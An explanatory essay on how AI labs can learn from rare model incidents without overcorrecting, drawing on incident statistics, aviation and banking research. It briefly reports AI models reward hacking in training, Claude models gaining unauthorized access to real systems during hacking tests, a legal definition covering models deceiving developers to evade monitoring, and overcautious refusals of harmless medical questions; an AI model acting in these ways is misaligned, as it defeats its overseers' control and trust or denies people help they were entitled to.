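# How AI labs can learn from model incidents without overlearning

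## Model incidents, the fixes open to a lab, and the ways to learn badly from them

A model incident is an event in which an AI model behaves in a harmful or clearly unintended way, in public use or in testing, and its developer investigates. The models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. The companies that build them are called labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. After an incident, a lab must decide what the event shows about the model and what to change, usually from one or a few cases and often within days. A fix is any change the lab makes as a result, to the model, its instructions, its filters, its tests or the lab's procedures.

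Laws and public databases mostly define incidents more narrowly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, covers only events that led to harm, as does the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident". The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes events that nearly caused harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, provided the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

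A lab that wants to learn from incidents should count near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't because of luck or a late safeguard. A near miss can expose the same flaw as an accident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If one faulty update produces the same wrong answer ten times, a lab that treats those answers as ten independent pieces of evidence will be too confident in its diagnosis.

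The setting of an incident also affects what a lab can conclude from it. The public uses a model with its instructions and filters in place, but testers often use it without them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's generally released Claude models have filters that block prohibited hacking work, while outside evaluators of hacking skill get versions with reduced filters so that they can measure what the model can do. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened under such conditions, including three in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Hacking tests also reward persistence in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so rare behavior has many chances to appear. A lab can learn a good deal from an intrusion in such a test about what the model may do when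 no filter stops it, but much less about what an ordinary customer will see.

Labs' own use of their models falls somewhere in between. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts versions with reduced safety filters as part of that use.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. This gives the model broad knowledge but does not yet make it a dependable assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the lab scores them, and training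 makes higher-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight the lab gives each signal shapes the resulting model.

Models that carry out tasks also learn in training environments, each made up of a task, its tools and a scoring rule. A model trained in a badly built environment learns the wrong behavior. Anthropic found a model adding too many disclaimers and caveats to its work because a reward meant to encourage honesty raised its score for them. This is reward hacking, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

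Two more layers act on the finished model. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A safety classifier is a separate model that scores requests, answers or actions and blocks those above a threshold. The lab also tests the whole system before release. OpenAI, for example, describes automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests and a trial with a small share of users. A bad answer that reaches the public can therefore start in the training data, a scoring rule, the system prompt or a classifier, and it has also got past the release tests.

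### The fixes

Fixes differ in how quickly they take effect, how much of the model's behavior they change and how easily a lab can reverse them. The times below are rough.

| Fix | Time to take effect | What it touches | Taking it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the system prompt | Hours | Every conversation in that product | Delete the line |
| A new classifier threshold | Hours, or weeks if the lab must first build the classifier | Every message that scores between the old threshold and the new one | Reset the number |
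| Rollback to an earlier version | About a day | Everything the newer version changed, good and bad | Release the newer version again |
| Further training | Days to weeks | Potentially any behavior of the model | Return to a copy saved beforehand |
| Repair of training environments | Weeks to months | Models that train on them afterwards | Restore the old environments, though models already trained stay as they are |
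| New release tests | The next launch | Which versions reach the public | Drop the test |
| New procedures | Days to months | How staff and outside testers work | Easy on paper, slower in habit |

OpenAI used two of the quicker fixes on this list in April 2025, when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night and then took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT to the previous version. Such fixes limit harm while people are still working out what happened. But a system prompt line or a filter leaves the model's learned tendency unchanged, so a developer who builds on the same model with different instructions may still get the old behavior.

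Anthropic's account describes some of the slower fixes. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, changed the environments responsible, and resumed from a copy saved before the behavior appeared. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of the environments for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and put those back only after repairing them. Other changes to procedure are much smaller. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the test, because a claim that turns out to be false can leave the model unsure which parts of its surroundings are real.

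Public records contain much more about what organizations did after an incident than about whether it helped. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) drew on 9,705 entries from three public collections of AI incidents and sorted the responses reported in the press. Their catalogue does not establish whether organizations carried out the responses they announced, or whether those responses reduced harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that there are still no clear processes for detecting, tracing and fixing incidents of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

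### One wrong answer about a dose

An invented case shows how a lab can choose the wrong fix. A parent asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller a small child may have. The chatbot gives the daily maximum as if it were a single dose, so a parent who followed the advice every six hours would give four times the daily limit. This parent checks the packet, the child is unharmed, and a screenshot reaches the lab.

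In a proportionate response, staff first reword the question and vary the medicine and the child's age. They find that the model confuses daily and single doses when a question includes the child's weight, but handles other dose questions well. That night they add a line to the system prompt telling the model to give the two doses separately and to refer parents to the label or a pharmacist. Over the following weeks they train the model to stop confusing the two. They then test it on questions that nobody used in designing the fix, including plenty of harmless ones.

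The lab could instead make the chatbot refuse every question about amounts of medicine. That would prevent a repeat, but it would be an overcorrection, a fix that blocks or degrades much behavior that was fine. The chatbot would turn away nurses checking a chart and parents who will guess the dose if they get no answer. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT health questions. Even if only a small part of those questions concern doses, a blanket refusal would produce many false refusals (refusals of requests that deserved an answer).

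Current models seldom refuse so bluntly. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused outright 0.06% of the time. That figure counts only replies with no useful content, but a model can also be too cautious within an answer. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) examines one such case, in which a model auditing cancer treatment recommendations marks as unsupported a recommendation that only needed a qualified review.

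A third lab might add a filter for the exact wording in the screenshot. This is a brittle patch, which stops the failure seen but not close variants of it, so the next parent who writes "toddler" instead of "two-year-old" gets the dangerous number. Google had a similar problem in January 2026, after The Guardian reported misleading AI summaries above health searches. Google removed the summaries for the flagged phrases, but the British Liver Trust warned, according to Android Authority, that a small change of wording, such as "lft reference range" for a liver function test, still brought them up. Storyboard18 reported that checks some hours later found no summaries on the reworded searches, so the gap may not have lasted. Google also disputed how much was wrong, and told Gizmodo that its clinicians had found the information accurate in many instances.

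Overcorrection and the brittle patch are both forms of overlearning, which means acting on a lesson that is broader, narrower or more certain than the evidence from an incident supports. Underlearning means failing to change something the evidence showed to be wrong. A lab that dismissed the screenshot as a freak result without rerunning the question would never find the confusion over body weight. If staff had rerun the question hundreds of times in many forms and found nothing, leaving the model alone could have been reasonable. Anthropic admits to some underlearning. Human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

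A fix can be both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a lab blocks every message that contains both "dose" and "child". The filter would block a question about when a child's second vaccine dose is due but miss a parent's question about how many spoonfuls of medicine a toddler can have.

Safety filters can miss dangerous medical requests and block harmless medical questions. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam dataset. Meta's Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 98.6% of the dangerous requests, missing 15, but wrongly blocked 7.4% of the harmless questions. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked only 0.2% of the harmless questions but caught just 46% of the dangerous requests. Putting Llama Guard in front of a model that already handled the dangerous requests well reduced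 unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the model's score for steering people toward safe help fell from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter mostly replaced a considered reply with a bare block.

A lab cannot infer how often a model refuses harmless instructions from how often it obeys harmful ones. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured both rates for 72 models and found essentially no correlation between them (−0.099 on a scale from −1 to 1).

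### Overfitting, and where the likeness stops

Overfitting is a related mistake, in which a statistical model matches chance details in its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The brittle patch is the clearest case, since it in effect memorizes one example.

The same thin evidence can support both a blanket refusal and a block on a single question, though the two look like opposites. The lab's data consist of one question that the chatbot should not have answered as it did. A rule that blocks only that question makes no mistakes on these data, and neither does a rule that blocks everything. To tell the two rules apart, the lab needs other cases, especially harmless ones that resemble the incident.

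Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained a small open model to refuse harmful requests. When the training set held only harmful requests, the model also refused every harmless rewrite of them, because it had learned to refuse the innocent wording around the harm, including phrases like "Can you help me". Adding harmless examples helped much more when their wording closely matched that of the harmful ones. With about 22,000 general harmless examples, the model refused 95.75% of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. With 248 closely matched examples, it refused 0.99%. However, the model trained with the matched examples failed to refuse between 2% and 8% of requests on three harmful test sets, compared with at most 1.4% with the general examples. It also still refused more than half of the questions in one especially hard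 harmless set.

Overlearning from an incident differs from textbook overfitting because a lab's fix changes the data the lab sees next, whereas a statistician gets new data whatever they have concluded. If the chatbot refuses all dose questions, it gives no more dose answers, so its public use can't show that most of them would have been right.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once on a hot stove. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa) says that the cat would then never jump even on a cold stove. Suppose many people each try an unfamiliar option that is equally likely to gain or lose one point, so its true average is zero. Half of them lose on the first try, never go back, and continue to believe that the option loses a point. The other half keep trying it and learn that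 it averages zero. The group's average belief is therefore minus half a point, even though everyone reasoned sensibly from what they saw. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell) extends the theory to learners who try the option less often rather than giving it up.

One form of overlearning is easier for a lab to notice than the other. The next dangerous answer exposes a brittle patch, but an overcorrection produces no dangerous answers, and many of the people it turns away will leave without complaining. To check for overcorrection, a lab can put the blocked questions to the model in a test, where nobody will act on the replies, and count how many of the answers are right.

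## How much a single rare failure can show

A lab that receives a screenshot of a wrong dose has one case to learn from and can't wait for more. Organizational researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in companies and agencies whose failures are rare and expensive. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organizations turn infrequent events into lessons, and how far those lessons should be trusted. The "fewer" covers events that never happened, such as a collision that two pilots narrowly avoided. According to March and colleagues, an organization can experience an event more richly or simulate experience it didn't have.

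### Getting more out of one event

"Richly" has a fairly definite meaning here, set out in detail in *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009). An organization can take in more aspects of an event, more interpretations of it, and more preferences about how it should have turned out.

People can notice more aspects of an event if they ask, while it is still going on, what it means so far, what their response means, and whether that response has changed what they believe. They then learn from handling the event as well as from its consequences. In the dose case, besides the wrong answer, staff could study how long the screenshot took to reach them, why the release tests didn't catch the problem, and whether the line they added to the system prompt that night changed the answers as they expected. If it didn't, they have learned something about the model that wasn't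 in the original transcript.

A lab can get more interpretations by asking more people, and different kinds of people. A pharmacist who reads the transcript may notice that the chatbot never asked what strength of medicine the parent had. An engineer may suspect that the cause was training examples that list daily maximums beside body weights. These lessons may well conflict. Beck and Plowman treat that as an advantage, at least early on, because a wider range of interpretations gives an organization more possible responses.

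People disagree about which outcomes are good, so arguing about an incident shows a company its own preferences, including what it is trying to protect. One manager may call the dose case a lucky escape, while another worries more about the false refusals that a strict fix would cause.

Beck and Plowman argue that middle managers are well placed to interpret unusual events because they deal with both top executives and people lower down. Executives usually decide what such an event means, but they can miss what those lower down have seen. Middle managers can draw out conflicting interpretations at the start and combine them later, when the organization has to act.

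Their counterexample is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. *Dealing with Unusual Experiences* (Garud, Dunbar and Bartel, 2010) describes the disagreement that preceded it. A blurry image suggested that foam had hit the underside of the wing. Foam had fallen on most earlier flights without causing significant damage, but some engineers thought this piece looked larger. NASA staff could not agree whether this was an urgent safety problem or a maintenance job for after the landing. The engineers who wanted tests had to prove the danger during the flight. They lost the argument, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

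According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, investigators of one failed flight went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months. That much detail can show how the flight went wrong, but not how often flights like it would go wrong. Likewise, if ten specialists read the same transcript and each form a hypothesis about the model, they still have only one observation of it.

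### Events that almost happened, or might have

March and colleagues also draw on near-histories, which are events that almost happened, and hypothetical histories, which are events that could have happened if some plausible condition had been different. The case for using them is that actual history is only one of many possible histories. The parent in the dose case checked the packet, but the next parent may not. Flight Safety Foundation's *The Need for Learning From All Operations* (2022) applies the same idea to aviation and recommends that airlines consider the full range of possible events, including those that did not occur.

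Near-histories are also more common. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports that the nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. Studying only the accidents would have left out about six in seven of these events.

A near-history, an event that almost happened, supports opposite lessons. When two planes narrowly miss each other, the crews have come close to disaster, but their procedures have also worked. March and colleagues point out that the event alone doesn't settle which lesson to draw, and later research on near misses found that people often prefer the comforting one.

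Hypothetical histories take even less effort to produce. A lab could ask what would have happened if the dose had gone to an automatic pill dispenser instead of a parent. This can expose a danger before anyone encounters it. But whoever writes the scenario also chooses the causes, so a team that already believes in one explanation will tend to imagine histories that confirm it. Labs can partly guard against this by testing many of their scenarios on the model to see what it does.

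### A lesson people share and a lesson that is true

March and colleagues judge lessons by their reliability and validity. A lesson is reliable, in their sense, if people hold it publicly, share it and keep to it over time. It is valid if it helps them understand, predict and control what happens. The two terms are easy to confuse because the everyday meaning of "reliable" is closer to "valid".

An organization needs its lessons to be both shared and correct. Suppose a model gets a medicine dose wrong. If the training team thinks the mention of body weight confused the model and the product team blames the system prompt, each may undo the other's work. But a shared lesson can still be wrong. A lab may publish a clear account of the incident, and everyone in the company may learn to recite the cause, even though nobody has checked it. Staff can check a lesson by testing its predictions. If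 mentioning body weight causes the error, then removing the weight should fix it, and adding a weight to questions about other medicines should cause similar errors.

*The Politics of Learning from Rare Events* examines how four groups drew lessons from the sinking of the ferry *Estonia* in 1994. Some of the knowledge they gained was valid and reliable, but more often it was only partly so. The study describes conflict among them as essential to learning, because they considered different aspects of the disaster. This is some reason to seek accounts of an AI incident from outside evaluators as well as from the lab.

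According to Starbuck's *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* (2009), people may respond to the uncertainty after a rare event by thinking wishfully, relying on prior beliefs, misjudging probabilities, searching for more data, acting cautiously or playing to an audience. Playing to an audience is a particular risk after a public incident, because customers and journalists can see a new filter the next day but not a week of careful testing. People also notice the unusual and external aspects of a rare event, which discourages them from drawing lessons for the whole organization. Starbuck thinks prior beliefs matter most, because people who think they have nothing to learn seldom learn. Effective learning from rare events is uncommon, according to Starbuck, who nonetheless thinks an active effort can bring large benefits.

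Lampel, Shamsie and Shapira (2009) explain in *Experiencing the Improbable* that rare events can be defined in two ways. A rare event can be one with a low estimated probability, usually calculated from how often it has happened. It can also be one that matters because certain features stand out to the people involved and call for interpretation. *Learning Through Rare Events*, which studies interruptions at the Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Museum, including the collapse of its roof, takes the second approach. It describes such interruptions as exposing an organization's weaknesses and revealing its capabilities, and their frequency has little bearing on either.

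Labs need both to study individual failures and to measure how often they happen. One transcript can be enough to prove that a model is capable of something, but it is little evidence of how often the model does it, which a lab usually needs to know to tell whether a fix worked.

### One event in a million conversations

Suppose a lab finds one failure in a million conversations. The best estimate of the failure rate is one per million, but many other rates would also fit the data. If the conversations are independent and equally likely to fail, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of rare events. If the average number of failures expected is λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ).

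A 95% interval leaves out the rates that would make the observation surprising. If the true rate were 0.025 per million, the lab would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing any failure. If it were 5.6 per million, the lab would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one or none. The interval therefore runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per million, a more than 200-fold range. For a product with a hundred million conversations a month, the low end would mean two or three failures a month and the high end about 560.

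Suppose the lab then makes a change, and the next million conversations are clean, meaning they contain no failures. If the true rate is one per million and the fix does nothing, this will still happen about 37% of the time, since e^(−1) is about 0.37. Someone who began with even odds between a perfect fix and a useless one should now be about 73% confident in the perfect one. To exclude a rate of one per million at the 95% level, the lab needs about three million clean conversations, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

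| True rate per million | Chance that the next million are clean | Clean conversations needed to exclude this rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 30 million |
| 0.5 | 61% | 6 million |
| 1 | 37% | 3 million |
| 3 | 5% | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 600,000 |

A clean record is especially weak evidence that a partial fix worked. If a fix halves a failure rate of one per million runs, the chance of seeing no failures in a million runs rises only from 37% to 61%. The same arithmetic applies to airlines. Haunschild and Sullivan put fatal accidents at about one in three million flights, so an airline would need about nine million flights without one before that record alone showed that its own rate was lower.

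Real conversations, however, are not independent. Users share prompts that cause a failure, so failures cluster, and a period without failures is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The calculation also assumes that the lab notices every failure. If users report only one in a hundred, the lab needs about three hundred million conversations without a report to draw the same conclusion.

Incident counts also need the right denominator. Flight Safety Foundation gives an example with two air traffic control sectors, Blue and Red. Aircraft are climbing or descending in 70% of Blue's incidents and 50% of Red's, but they spend 70% of their flight time climbing or descending in Blue and only 10% in Red. A minute of climb or descent in Red is therefore nine times as likely to produce an incident as a minute of level flight, while in Blue the two are equally risky. Workshop audiences usually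 conclude from the incident percentages that Blue has the bigger problem with climbs and descents. Similarly, if half of a lab's incidents came from very long conversations, staff would need to know what share of all use came from very long conversations before blaming the length.

### Improvement without a fix, and more reports without more failures

A more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually bad one, even if nobody intervenes. This is regression to the mean, and it affects labs because they choose what to fix based on what just went wrong.

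Suppose a model has 100 separate flaws, each of which causes a failure once in ten million conversations. Over a million conversations, the lab will see about ten failures, nearly all from different flaws. Suppose it tries to fix each of those flaws, and none of the fixes works. In the next million conversations, only about one failure will come from a flaw the lab tried to fix, so about nine in ten fixes will seem to have worked. The total will still be about ten, because flaws the lab hadn't seen before will cause the rest. The lab will see that nothing has improved only if it counts all serious failures, not just repeats of old ones. Otherwise this can lead to superstitious learning, in which people become confident in an action that did not cause the outcome.

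The usual way to avoid mistaking a chance drop in failures for the effect of a fix is to use a comparison group. If the lab applies the fix to a random half of conversations, chance will lower the failure rate about equally in both halves, but a working fix will lower it further in the half that receives it. For a failure as rare as one in a million conversations, each half still has to be very large to show the difference.

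Publicity can also raise the number of reported incidents. Haunschild and Sullivan note that reported incidents rose substantially after the US aviation regulator introduced a computerized surveillance system in 1984. The rise reflects changes in reporting more than changes in flying. Accidents are hard to conceal and airlines reported them accurately, so the researchers analyzed accidents and incidents separately as well as together.

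A news story about a chatbot can make users report more of its failures. Suppose users report 1% of failures before the story and 5% after it. If the lab then halves the number of failures, it will still receive two and a half times as many reports as before the story. When interest fades and users go back to reporting 1%, reports will drop by four-fifths, and staff may credit their latest change. A lab can reduce this problem by checking a random sample of conversations in the same way before and after the fix.

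### Whether organizations improve after failures

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines became safer after their own accidents and incidents. They collected 1,346 such events at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, and two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories. They compared each airline's yearly rate of events, which averaged 4.07 per 100,000 departures, with its record over the previous three years. They gave recent years more weight and allowed for differences in size, age, profits and the severity of earlier events.

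Airlines with more past events had slightly lower event rates later, by about 0.04 per 100,000 departures for each extra past event. Variety in the causes was associated with a much larger improvement. When the causes within each past event were more varied by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, airlines had an estimated 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth below the average. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, about two-fifths below the average. After accounting for variety across events, the number of past events no longer had a statistically significant effect, although the two rise together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

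An airline executive gave an example of how comparing different accidents can help. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew at the same airline forgot to replace covers on a plane's engines, and the engines lost their oil in flight. Each accident alone looked like a mistake by the pilot or the crew. When the airline considered them together, it found that by emphasizing on-time departures, it had hurried both the pilot and the mechanics.

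An airline's past errors of one type did not reduce its later errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause. Haunschild and Sullivan doubt that regression to the mean explains the exception, because it should have affected accidents with several causes too. But regression to the mean could explain their finding about the number of past events, since an airline that has just had three bad years is likely to improve anyway.

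Variety also benefited mainly specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft. The major carriers did not benefit, and seemed to learn from the whole industry's experience instead. A longer list of causes may also partly reflect a more thorough investigation. Even so, the study gives labs some reason to compare their incidents, including those that seem unrelated.

Rocket launches are a cleaner case in one respect, because failures are hard to hide. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied the world's orbital launch industry from 1957 to 2004 in *Failing to learn?*. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports that launch organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of success faster. That doesn't make a large failure worth having. Morgan's *Learning From Failed Attempts*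 reports that Madsen recommends learning from smaller and less costly mistakes.

These studies also have a selection problem. An organization that keeps losing rockets may lose its funding and stop launching, so the ones still launching after a failure are not a random sample. But researchers can count every launch and every failure, while an AI lab seldom has a complete count of its model's failures because many bad answers go unnoticed.

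Medical devices present the opposite problem, with many reports whose meaning is uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database, MAUDE, of reports in which a device may have malfunctioned or contributed to harm, but a report doesn't establish that the device was at fault. *Noise as Signal in Learning from Rare Events*, by Maslach and co-authors (2018), draws on MAUDE and, as its title suggests, treats some of this noise as informative.

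In one reported case, a piece of medical equipment crashed during a heart procedure because of an antivirus scan. The manufacturer could learn from this that hospitals scan their computers and that its equipment has to cope, rather than dismiss the report because the scan caused the crash. The total number of such reports can't show whether devices are becoming safer, because people's willingness to report problems also changes. A database of these reports is therefore more useful for finding problems to investigate than for measuring whether a fix worked.

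### How AI models change the problem

An airline can't repeat a flight with the same crew, weather and worn part, but a lab can come much closer to repeating a model's failure. Every copy of a released model has the same learned parameters, so a flaw that appears in one conversation is present in all the copies. The lab may also have a full record of what the model received and wrote, and it can easily rerun the case many times. If the wrong dose comes back in 300 of 1,000 reruns, the 95% interval for the failure rate on that question runs from about 27% to 33%, whereas the interval from the original event spanned a factor of more than 200.

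Those reruns measure how often the model fails when asked that sort of question. How often the public meets the failure also depends on how often people ask, and the lab needs records of ordinary use to learn that. Such records can have gaps, for instance where a lab deletes conversations to protect privacy. Identical copies of the model can also behave differently with another system prompt, other tools or a longer conversation, so a model that passes the reruns in one product may still fail in another.

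Labs release new models every few months, which makes the small-sample problem worse. Airlines can fly one type of aircraft for decades, and each safe flight adds to what they know about it. Evidence about an old AI model applies to its successor only as far as the two share the flaw. The new model may have lost the flaw without anyone fixing it, or it may fail in a way the old test doesn't catch. Staff may also lose interest. Liu and Triantis, who modeled how organizations respond to serious errors, describe a learning phase followed by a forgetting phase.

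A lab may have time to collect enough data on a failure in ordinary chatbot use before the next model arrives. At the rate OpenAI gives for health questions, ChatGPT receives three million in under two hours. Collecting enough data is harder with long, expensive tests. A lab that ran such tests 50,000 times on each new model and never saw a failure would need sixty models to exclude a rate of one per million, and even then only if all sixty had the same rate.

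## How organizations come to believe in fixes that did nothing

When a lab can't collect enough data to tell whether a fix worked, its staff will usually form an opinion anyway. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people have misjudged how their actions and the outcomes are connected. Believing that the fix worked seems reasonable to the staff because things improved after they made it.

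The idea goes back to experiments the psychologist B. F. Skinner published in 1948. According to Zollo's *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005), Skinner dropped food into the cages of hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever the birds were doing. The pigeons began to repeat what they had been doing before the first few deliveries, such as walking in circles. Later experiments with people partly confirmed the result.

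### Targets that a fix barely affects

Levitt and March argue that organizations repeat the routines that meet their targets and drop the ones that miss, and that they care more about whether they hit a target than about the margin. This works as long as the result depends on the routine. When times are very good or targets are low, almost any routine succeeds, and a company becomes attached to whichever one it happened to try first. When times are very bad or targets are high, every routine fails, and the company keeps changing routines in search of one that works.

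Suppose a lab's model causes an average of nine serious failures a month, varying only by chance. If the target is no more than 20 failures, the lab will meet it practically every month, and staff will credit whatever they are doing. If the target is no more than two, the lab will miss it in over 99% of months. Even with a fix that halved the average, the lab would still miss that target about five months in six, so staff might well throw out a good fix.

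Changing targets make this worse. Companies often adjust their targets to recent results, and Levitt and March point out that when a target follows results very closely, success becomes almost random. If the lab aims for fewer failures than last month, it will succeed about 45% of the time without changing anything, and each success will seem to confirm that the latest fix worked. A target that adjusts very slowly tends to produce long runs of success or failure. Organizations also change what they measure, and a lab that stops counting minor failures soon after a fix will see its total fall even if the fix did nothing.

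A superstition can survive a clear failure, too. Levitt and March observe that supporters of a policy tend to read its failure as a sign that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough. If a dangerous answer gets past a new filter, its builders may ask for a stricter one, even though the filter may have been aimed at the wrong thing. Companies also promote managers whose results were good, which leaves top executives too sure that they can control risks.

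When organizations copy a fix from one another, the fix can seem better supported than it is. If three labs adopt a fourth lab's fix and none of the four sees the failure again, the fix appears to have worked four times. But if the failure was rare everywhere, its absence at the four labs is little evidence that the fix works, and the three labs' decision to copy it adds none. Levitt and March warn that some of what organizations learn from one another is their own earlier beliefs repeated back to them.

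### Confidence and results in bank mergers

Zollo looked for superstitious learning among banks that buy other banks. Managers seldom find out how well an acquisition went, because the acquired bank merges into the buyer and its results can no longer be separated out. Zollo argues that they then judge their skill by the number of deals they have done. He calls it a confidence trap when their confidence grows faster than their understanding of what makes a deal succeed.

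Banc One had a lot of experience moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems. When it bought a Colorado bank that was already partway through changing systems, it tried to do both conversions at once, and a long period of instability followed. Zollo suggests that Banc One trusted its routine too much.

For the main test, Zollo surveyed the largest US bank holding companies in 1996. The final sample was 167 acquisitions by 29 banks between 1986 and 1995. A senior manager at each bank rated its deals on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great", and Zollo calculated what share of a bank's earlier deals had received one of the top two ratings. Zollo measured how the next deal turned out by comparing the buyer's stock return over the following three years with the return on companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of market value to book value.

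Managers' ratings of their deals had almost no correlation with these returns (0.06). Banks that rated more of their past deals successful also did worse on the next one. A share one standard deviation higher (about 38 percentage points) was associated with a three-year return about 21 percentage points lower, after controlling for the bank's size, the quality of the bank it bought and several other factors.

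Zollo then tested whether experience, written tools and variety changed this relationship. The tools included checklists, integration manuals and staffing models. A bank's experience counted as varied if the banks it had bought differed in profitability before the purchase. The table shows what Zollo's coefficients imply.

| Bank | Difference in three-year return when perceived past success is one standard deviation higher |
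|---|---|
| Average in all three respects (about 11 earlier deals and five written tools) | 14 points lower |
| More experienced (about 21 earlier deals) | 32 points lower |
| More written tools (eight or nine) | 5 points higher |
| More varied experience (by one standard deviation) | No difference |

These figures come from the working paper. In the published version, Zollo (2009), in *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, reports the same pattern.

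Zollo worried that regression to the mean might explain the basic result, so put more weight on the finding that the effect grew with experience. But regression to the mean should only bring a lucky bank's results back toward the average, not push them below it. The measures are a bigger weakness. A bank's stock price over three years reflects everything the bank does, and the three-year periods overlap when one bank makes several deals. Zollo also inferred confidence from how managers rated their past, rather than measuring it directly. With only 29 banks, the exact sizes in the table are unreliable.

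### What carries over to engineering

The results of some model fixes are much easier to see than the results of a merger. If the model often repeats a wrong answer when staff rerun the question, an engineer who is too sure of a fix will find out within the hour that it didn't work. If the failure occurs once in a million conversations, the results from the weeks after the fix can be as hard to interpret as a bank's stock price after a merger. Zollo's finding should therefore apply mainly to rare failures that a lab can't reproduce and to fixes that nobody checked afterward.

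Zollo also expects the value of each remedy to depend on how easy results are to measure. When they are easy to measure, writing lessons down may help less, and varied experience may even do harm by making good solutions harder to pick out. A team that can reproduce a failure may be better off rerunning the test.

The evidence that written tools help with rare failures is encouraging but indirect. Zollo's explanation is that managers who write a manual have to spell out what they think causes what, which exposes hidden assumptions. But the study counted tools, and a bank could have a checklist and a training package without ever reviewing whether an old deal worked. A lab could likewise fill a handbook with fixes it never tested. The result on variety has some support from another study, in which Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines improved more when their past accidents and incidents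 had more varied causes.

### How stopping protects a mistaken fear

An organization can also keep a false belief because it has stopped doing what would correct it. This is the hot stove effect again, which Denrell and March use to explain why people and organizations avoid risky and unfamiliar options even when they don't particularly dislike risk.

An organization that has an unlucky start stops trying, so it never gets the later results that would show its fear was mistaken. If the start is lucky, the organization continues, and later results correct its false hope.

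Suppose 100 labs each let a model answer a new kind of question. The true rate of bad answers is one in ten, which every lab would accept. Each lab checks the model's first ten answers. If two or more are bad, it blocks that kind of question permanently. Otherwise it lets the model answer 1,000 more and checks those too.

| Bad answers in the first ten | Labs | First estimate of the bad-answer rate | What the lab does | Final estimate |
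|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 0% | Checks 1,000 more | 9.9% |
| One | 39 | 10% | Checks 1,000 more | 10% |
| Two or more | 26 | 23% on average | Blocks the questions | 23% on average |
| All labs | 100 | 10% on average | | 13.5% on average |

After the first ten answers, the labs' estimates are right on average, because the 35 that are too optimistic balance the 26 that are too pessimistic. Later checks correct only the optimistic ones, so the average estimate gets worse as the labs collect more evidence, even though every lab counts correctly and none is biased. The 26 pessimistic labs also have no reason to suspect a mistake, because they have had no bad answers since the block.

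Denrell proves that the bias remains even if a bad start leads a lab to take a smaller sample rather than stop completely. If the 26 labs in the example had checked ten more answers instead of none, their average estimate would have fallen only to about 17%, and the average across all labs would still have been too high, at 11.7%.

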